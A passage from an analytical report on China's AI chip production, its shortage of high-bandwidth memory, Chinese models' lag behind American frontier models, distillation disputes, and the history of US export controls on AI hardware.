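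Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which need one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs, which need two. That is roughly 2 million dies. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could have covered both years' output, even after losses in packaging. SMIC did make some Ascend dies, but Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei would have produced far fewer chips without TSMC's. They expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

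The deal also gave Huawei far more compute per dollar than smuggled servers would have. If Huawei had enough memory to turn 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, the chips would provide about 1.1 million H100e before packaging losses. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $500 million would buy finished servers with about 28,000 H100e.

### Memory is the tighter limit

SMIC could probably make more dies in 2026 than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei needs at most a third of SMIC's advanced capacity. But Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the logic die. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market.

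The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. With earlier purchases and other suppliers, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM. The estimate for this year's 1.5 million Ascends shows how Huawei is coping:

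| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the HBM it sells as its own. The Information reported that Huawei's next flagship chip, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites that report, along with TechRadar's objection that it relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

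Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the HBM shortage. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which is close to Epoch AI's forecast. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and didn't expect Huawei to build half its chips with it.

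Prices also suggest a severe shortage. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that the price of the 950DT had risen 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,255). That is about $74,000 per H100e, nearly as much as Chinese buyers paid per H100e for Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar as the 950DT, assuming a 950DT price of $20,000. At the price Reuters gives, the B300 offers more than 6 times as much.

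To estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI compares how much usable memory each company gets and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the gap in output:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The gap for 2026 is much larger than the 25-fold gap in actual output because it excludes chips with foreign or slower memory. By 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The memory gap narrows because CXMT is projected to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of that gain. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for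 training them, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

### Linking weaker chips into one machine

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips so closely that they work almost like one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 290 H100s, compared with 180 for an Nvidia rack of B200s, but it needs five times as many chips.

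It also needs much more electricity. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that 42 of these systems use about 23 MW, or 1.9 kW per H100e. Colossus 2 needs less than half as much per H100e.

Huawei planned to follow the CloudMatrix with a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 Ascend 950s in late 2026, but the one it exhibited in July had only 1,024 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). In September, Huawei (2026) announced the Atlas 960E, which connects up to 4,096 next-generation chips and is equivalent to about 4,000 H100s. The air-cooled version is due in the third quarter of 2027. Matching today's Colossus 2 would take about 365 Atlas 960Es, or 1.5 million chips.

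It is unclear how many linked systems Huawei has installed. The company announced in September that customers were using more than 1,000. 董 says these are Ascend 950 systems, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. TechNode's version is more plausible because a thousand CloudMatrix systems would need 384,000 910Cs, while a thousand machines like the one shown in July would need nearly every Ascend 950 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

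Chips become harder to connect as their number grows. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's CloudMatrix, 384 chips can do the same, but at less than half the speed per chip. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so in a SuperPoD neighboring chips have fast links, while distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how serious the congestion is.

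The optical parts that join the racks also use power and break down. Huawei says the Atlas 960E needs 5,500 of its new optical units in place of 48,000 conventional ones, which saves 550 kW and keeps each system available 99.8% of the time. At that rate, if 365 systems failed independently, all would be working at once only about half the time. A big training run would have to continue without the broken systems or stop often.

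Software is probably the most serious weakness. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which Nvidia has been refining since 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, below the 76% expected from its specifications. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

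### Have Chinese chips trained a large model?

The best evidence that they can comes from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham tested the claim by working out what such a run would need. LongCat uses an average of only 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

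6 × 4.8 × 10^10 × 3.5 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Meituan also disclosed that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. This rules out the 910C and the 950 but fits the older 910B, which has 64 GB. Cunningham assumes that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and allows for time lost to breakdowns. The run would then have taken about 33 days. The claim is therefore plausible and internally consistent, but no outsider has verified it. Meituan has not published the duration, utilization or failure rate, and its own statement is the only evidence that the run never had to return to an earlier copy of the model.

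Even if the claim is true, the run was small by frontier standards. Fifty thousand 910Bs have the peak speed of about 19,000 H100s, and 10^25 FLOP is about one percent of the estimated compute for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Independent benchmarks place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. The chips may not be fully Chinese either. If they were 910Bs, many of their dies probably came from TSMC.

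The other much-discussed evidence is a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. Bloomberg's report is good evidence that a real discussion leaked, but it doesn't confirm the figures.

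Cunningham checked Liang's four-to-one ratio against chip specifications and a performance model. For running models, one of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs, so the ratio is reasonable and perhaps slightly pessimistic. For training, one GB300 does the work of eight to ten. Cunningham also found that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its reinforcement learning. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the training of its V4 model, but nobody has shown that it used them for pretraining.

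These estimates also make it possible to work out what a frontier run on Chinese chips would take. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, his estimate for the Chinese model Kimi K3, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. At the central rate, a 90-day run would need:

- about 113,000 chips for 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models;
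- about 1.07 million chips for the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs this year. A Chinese developer that got a third of them could train a model of the smaller size on Chinese chips alone, if the software worked reliably. A run like GPT-6 Astra's would take more than three times the year's production. In both cases the developer would also need chips for experiments, which Cunningham thinks take at least four times as much compute as the final run.

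### Why Nvidia still dominates frontier training

Chinese chips now have more than half of their home market, but Li (2026) finds in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that they haven't displaced Nvidia from the most demanding work. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

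This division of labor makes sense if a GB300 does the work of three 950DTs when running a model and eight or more when training one. Faults also do more damage in training. If a server fails while answering a user, another can take over, but a fault in a training run can hold up thousands of chips or spoil weeks of work. A developer that already has working CUDA code and some Nvidia chips has little reason to risk its most important run on Huawei's software.

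Chinese developers would also struggle to fill a frontier-size cluster by combining chips from different Chinese companies. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Cunningham, and Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX is supplying 100,000 to ByteDance this year. The companies' chips use different software, networks and number formats, so a developer can give them separate jobs but can't easily use them together in one training run.

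Huawei's position could improve as more developers use its chips. Nvidia learned much of what it knows about software from customers who pushed its chips to their limits, and the shortage of Nvidia chips now forces Chinese companies to do the same with Huawei's. The Ascend 950 can also run CUDA-style code, which earlier Ascend chips could not.

### What electricity can offset

McGuire, who supports strict export controls, concedes that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. China generates over 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the American total, so it can fairly easily supply the extra power its inefficient chips need. If all the Ascend chips made in 2026 needed 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, as Huawei's Horinger site does, they would draw about 1.8 GW, less than 0.2% of China's electricity.

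The extra power is also cheap compared with the chips. Horinger uses about 1.25 kW more per H100e than Colossus 2. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that extra power costs about $900 a year, while the 950DTs needed to provide one H100e cost $74,000. Newer chips may not need extra energy to run models, since Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300.

Plentiful electricity lets China use chips that an American company might reject as wasteful, and build large sites without waiting years for a grid connection. But it can't replace missing HBM, raise SMIC's yield or fix CANN. For now, China has far more power than its chips can use, so more power stations would add almost nothing to its compute. The advantage would become valuable if chips became plentiful in China while American companies were still short of power.

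### The optimistic case

Huawei argues for comparing whole systems rather than individual chips. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in 2025 that linking less advanced chips would let Huawei compete with Nvidia at that level, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. The largest systems it plans are of frontier size. Converge Digest lists a "SuperCluster" for late 2026 with 524 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, or about 265,000 H100e, and another for late 2027 with about a million H100e. The 2026 system would need some 524,000 Ascend 950s, about half of this year's supply.

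Huawei has also moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, which could make Nvidia's lead smaller than Epoch AI predicts. Epoch AI expects that lead in chip performance to grow to 17.5-fold next year. It compares Nvidia's new Rubin chip, which performs 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, with the Ascend 950, which performs 2 × 10^15. The specifications of the Atlas 960E imply about 4 × 10^15 for its chips, so if the 960DT performs similarly and arrives on time, the gap will be closer to ninefold.

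In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) account for the faster schedule and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by optimizing its chips for less precise arithmetic. But SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so Huawei must also use bigger dies or more of them, and both make defects more costly. Huawei plans to begin stacking logic dies in its AI chips in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028, with much denser dies.

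Faster memory production would help Huawei more. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that with unlimited HBM, China's factories could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Huawei is also developing its own memory. At a conference in February 2027, it will present a design with twice as many data connections as the current standard, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026), but a conference paper is a long way from mass production.

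In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that this would still be only 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, would raise its output that year to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

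That reply is convincing on whether Huawei can catch Nvidia, but a Chinese developer can train a strong model without Huawei matching Nvidia's output. Twelve million H100e is about eight times what Colossus 2 has today, so if the scenario came true, Chinese chips could fill several clusters of today's frontier size around 2030. American companies, however, already plan to have a site with over 5 million H100e by the end of 2028.

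## How far behind are Chinese models, and why no further?

On most measures published in 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months. That lag is surprisingly short, given that Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute. A simple calculation, set out below, would put them nine to 15 months behind.

The recent measurements cover only a few models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba's latest model is Qwen3.8 Max, which NDTV discusses alongside Kimi K3. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so evaluators can't run them on their own machines as they can with DeepSeek's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones.

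### Measuring the lag

Using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Those data end in December 2025. At that point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, while the best Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the nine-point gap equals nearly eight months of progress. But scores for single models are rough, and the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max is as wide as 11 months of progress.

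The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated model ability and test difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then checked when an American model had first reached the ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which is about eight months older. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

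Two months later Z.ai did somewhat better with GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

Several other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They may slightly overstate China's lag if a closed Chinese model is better than the open ones. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by four months since January. UK AISI estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cyber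 tasks and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| What evaluators compared | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
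| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | May 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, overall | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | about 4 | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

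None of the figures for overall capability is recent enough to include GPT-6 Astra, released in September, or Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, so the current lag could be longer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but that figure is not a measurement.

A lag measured in months can mislead, even when the estimate is careful. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in May corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months to cover. Both figures can be right, because the lag in months depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's level, while the gap in points depends on how far the frontier has moved since. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, makes a related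 distinction between looking backward and looking forward. If American progress speeds up, China may need much longer to reach today's frontier than the backward-looking lag suggests.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look almost closed. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% for May and 6% for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

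A percentage like this depends almost entirely on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro's score was therefore 3% lower than GPT-5.5's on the first test and 44% lower on the second. Easy tests shrink the gap because both models score close to the maximum.

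Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with models only two months old, not eight. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them, including PortBench, were not public, so developers couldn't tune a model to them. Published tasks can also end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

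CAISI's figure also has weaknesses. It weights five domains equally, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, which were two of DeepSeek's worst results. A different weighting could easily shorten the estimated lag by a month or two.

How far Kimi K3 trails American models depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivaled the best public American models on key benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3 was much weaker in the cyber capabilities Amodei had been discussing. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),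 the model had to build attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

All these figures understate China's lag, because they compare only models that outsiders can test, and American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, made this point in January when he said the gap "may in fact be widening". In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored about seven points higher on the company's own index than Fable 5.2, its best public model. If a point on that index means roughly the same as a point on Epoch AI's, this difference is almost as large as the 8-point gap Epoch found between open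 and closed models in May. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but they seem to release them sooner. When American companies delay a release for safety reasons, the measured lag shrinks even if Chinese models haven't improved.

### The lag that compute alone would predict

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that effective compute grows *g*-fold a year on both sides, and that the follower always has *k* times less of it. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *k*-fold. If this takes *L* years, then g^L = k, and so:

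L = ln k / ln g

For k = 10 and g = 20, the lag is 2.30 / 3.00 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. If g is 6 instead, the lag is about 15 months. The lag is shorter when the field moves faster, because the leader was at the follower's level more recently.

| Follower's disadvantage (k) | g = 6 | g = 13 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
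| 10-fold | 15 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 31 months | 22 months | 18 months |

Nobody knows *g* exactly. If training compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold to sixfold, *g* is roughly 12 to 24. If compute per run only doubled each year and efficiency tripled, *g* would be 6.

The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any given time and put the same share of their fleets into the final training run. It also bases *k* on fleet sizes, and the ten-to-one ratio is only an estimate. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%, or about five to one. That ratio would predict a lag of six to 11 months, leaving much less to explain. But it compares whole countries, and the leading Chinese developers are probably worse off than the national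 totals suggest.

By the same formula, a lag of seven months corresponds to a compute disadvantage of about threefold if g = 6 and about sixfold if g = 20. Chinese developers perform as if they had between a third and a sixth of their American rivals' compute, but they seem to have only about a tenth.

### Small final runs and cheap imitation

The assumption that American and Chinese developers put equal shares of their compute into final training runs is probably wrong. American developers seem to use only a small share this way, so a Chinese developer can partly make up for having less compute by using a larger share. Suppose an American company puts 7% of its yearly compute into final runs, and a Chinese company with a tenth of the compute puts in 21%. The American company then uses 3.3 times as much compute for final runs, rather than ten times as much, and the predicted lag drops to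 between five and eight months.

The estimates for actual runs vary too much to confirm this. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly a quarter or more of what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, but only about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Chinese developers also need compute for more than final runs. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training, so they evidently can't just copy what others have found.

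Copying still saves a lot, because much of a leader's research compute goes into ideas that fail, and a follower who knows that something works can skip many of them. OpenAI previewed the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1. Ho also cites a case from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

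SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap as moving in cycles. A frontier developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and close in. This could explain why the lag measured by Epoch AI has ranged from four to 14 months. The cycles also mean that a short lag measured late in one is a poor guide to how long the next lag will be.

A lab that is behind can also improve a model without repeating pretraining. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The improvement must have come mostly from later stages of training.

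Imitation has limits, because even a developer who could copy a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Ho also notes that copying goes both ways. American companies read Chinese papers, and the open Chinese models are easier to study than closed American ones. If both sides gain equally from a published method, it does not reduce the effect of a tenfold gap in compute.

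### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, mainly helps the side that is behind. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers and the reasoning shown with them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the experiments and reinforcement learning that made those answers good.

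Very little compute is needed. Ho cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on that much text takes:

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the estimate for Kimi K3. At $25 per million, several times the price of GPT-5.4 mini's output, the tokens would cost about $2.5 million.

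The compute saved by distillation is harder to estimate. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%, so a model that is too small loses much of the skill. On some mathematics tests, distillation raised scores as much as a more than hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Ho guesses that the gain across a broad range of tasks is severalfold, probably less than tenfold. Distilled models may also do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reliable at long tasks.

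A threefold gain from distillation would cut a tenfold disadvantage to 3.3-fold, and the predicted lag to five to eight months. That is close to what evaluators find, but it is weak evidence that distillation explains the lag, because the example of larger final runs gave the same result. If both had their full threefold effect, the predicted lag would be less than a month. Something else must be lengthening it, probably that Chinese developers can run fewer experiments and take time to learn new methods.

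#### Accusations and replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak cyber results support the charge. This is plausible because Anthropic's safeguards block many cyber requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few cyber answers to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber training. GLM-5.3, released a month later, was much closer to the frontier in cyber.

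CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes distillation as part of a Chinese campaign to get around the shortage of chips. The main Chinese reply is that American companies are relabeling a normal technique as theft. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry practice. That is true in general, and OpenAI uses it to make small versions of its own models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) adds that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies published those models for others to use.

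American countermeasures against distillation have grown since April. Fudan University reports that the White House issued a policy memo, both houses of Congress worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism against the practice. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' outputs, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. By late November, Ahmed listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the main pressures on Chinese developers.

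It is too early to see an effect in the lag. If distillation is worth a threefold gain and the measures stopped all of it, then by the formula the lag would grow by four to seven months. They probably won't stop all of it, because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers its outputs, and some customers will pass them on. Keeping the strongest models in-house works better but costs revenue. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is easier to fix than most other causes. They separate what China could do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. The measured lag reflects both, so it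 doesn't show how far behind China would be on its own.

### What Chinese developers say about compute

Several leading Chinese researchers say compute holds them back. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American developers had ten to a hundred times more compute. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Lin as saying that OpenAI and others devote massive compute to next-generation research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Speakers at the conference estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years.

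A hundredfold disadvantage would imply a lag of 18 months or more, so Lin's upper figure looks too high for total compute. It might be right for research compute alone, since Alibaba has many customers to serve. Z.ai and MiniMax, by contrast, spent most of their compute on R&D in 2025.

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. Moonshot provided better evidence of a compute shortage in July, when it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had too little compute to serve them. A company is unlikely to turn away paying customers to make a political point. Brookings adds that start-ups are short of capital as well as chips, so export controls aren't the only cause.

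The opposing view is that a shortage of compute has made Chinese developers more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American companies, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, with a leaner Chinese approach that gives up some performance. DeepSeek invented methods that save memory and compute, and other developers have adopted them. Ho suggests that a company short of compute has more reason to gamble on a radical idea, because it has less to lose from a failed run than a leader does.

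Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, partly agreed. He was more optimistic than the other speakers and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He described Chinese developers as experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible" (GPUs are AI chips), but said they were unwilling to take the risks that would produce the next big idea. This is the opposite of Ho's suggestion, and the record so far supports Yao. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

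CAISI's price comparison gives some idea of the size of the efficiency advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are an imperfect guide to computing costs, but an advantage of this size is real, though fairly small and nowhere near enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Chinese developers probably did learn to economize because chips were scarce, but they would almost certainly have better models if they had more compute.

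### Is a giant cluster necessary?

No Chinese model has been at the frontier on a broad index when it came out, so none is a counterexample to the claim that a frontier model needs one of the largest clusters. Some have come first on individual tests. GLM-5.2 led a global ranking for agentic coding, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, with a score of 84.5%. But Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, chose which models to compare, and on the harder task of building attacks GLM-5.3 came third behind both.

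The Chinese record does refute a weaker version of the claim, that a developer needs a giant cluster to stay close. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do the computation estimated for Kimi K3's training run in 90 days. That is about half a percent of what Colossus 2 holds and a tenth of what Huawei's Horinger campus holds. Many companies could get a cluster of that size, and it would be enough to train a model like Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on several public benchmarks.

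Chinese models don't show whether a developer needs a large cluster to be *first*. Chinese developers lack large clusters, but they also have small fleets, less money and later access to new methods, and any of these could explain why they have never led. Anthropic's models are better evidence, because some of them advanced the frontier with training runs that needed only a few percent of the largest site. The remaining lag of four to eight months fits the marginal claim best: a shortage of compute delays Chinese developers by months, and they make up some of that time by learning from the companies ahead of them.

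## How much restricted hardware reaches China, and by which routes?

Chinese companies buy some foreign AI chips legally, get others through smugglers, and rent many more in data centers abroad. At the end of 2025, rental probably provided the most compute, equivalent to about a million H100s, followed by smuggling and then legal sales. Company accounts give a fairly good figure for legal sales, but the rented and smuggled amounts are much less certain because nobody has had to report them.

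### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has tightened its rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the A100 and other chips with fast arithmetic and fast connections. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. |
| October 2023 | BIS restricts the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia designs the H20, with much slower arithmetic. |
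| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the Diffusion Rule, which limits chip exports worldwide. |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for the H20, and sales stop. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule. |
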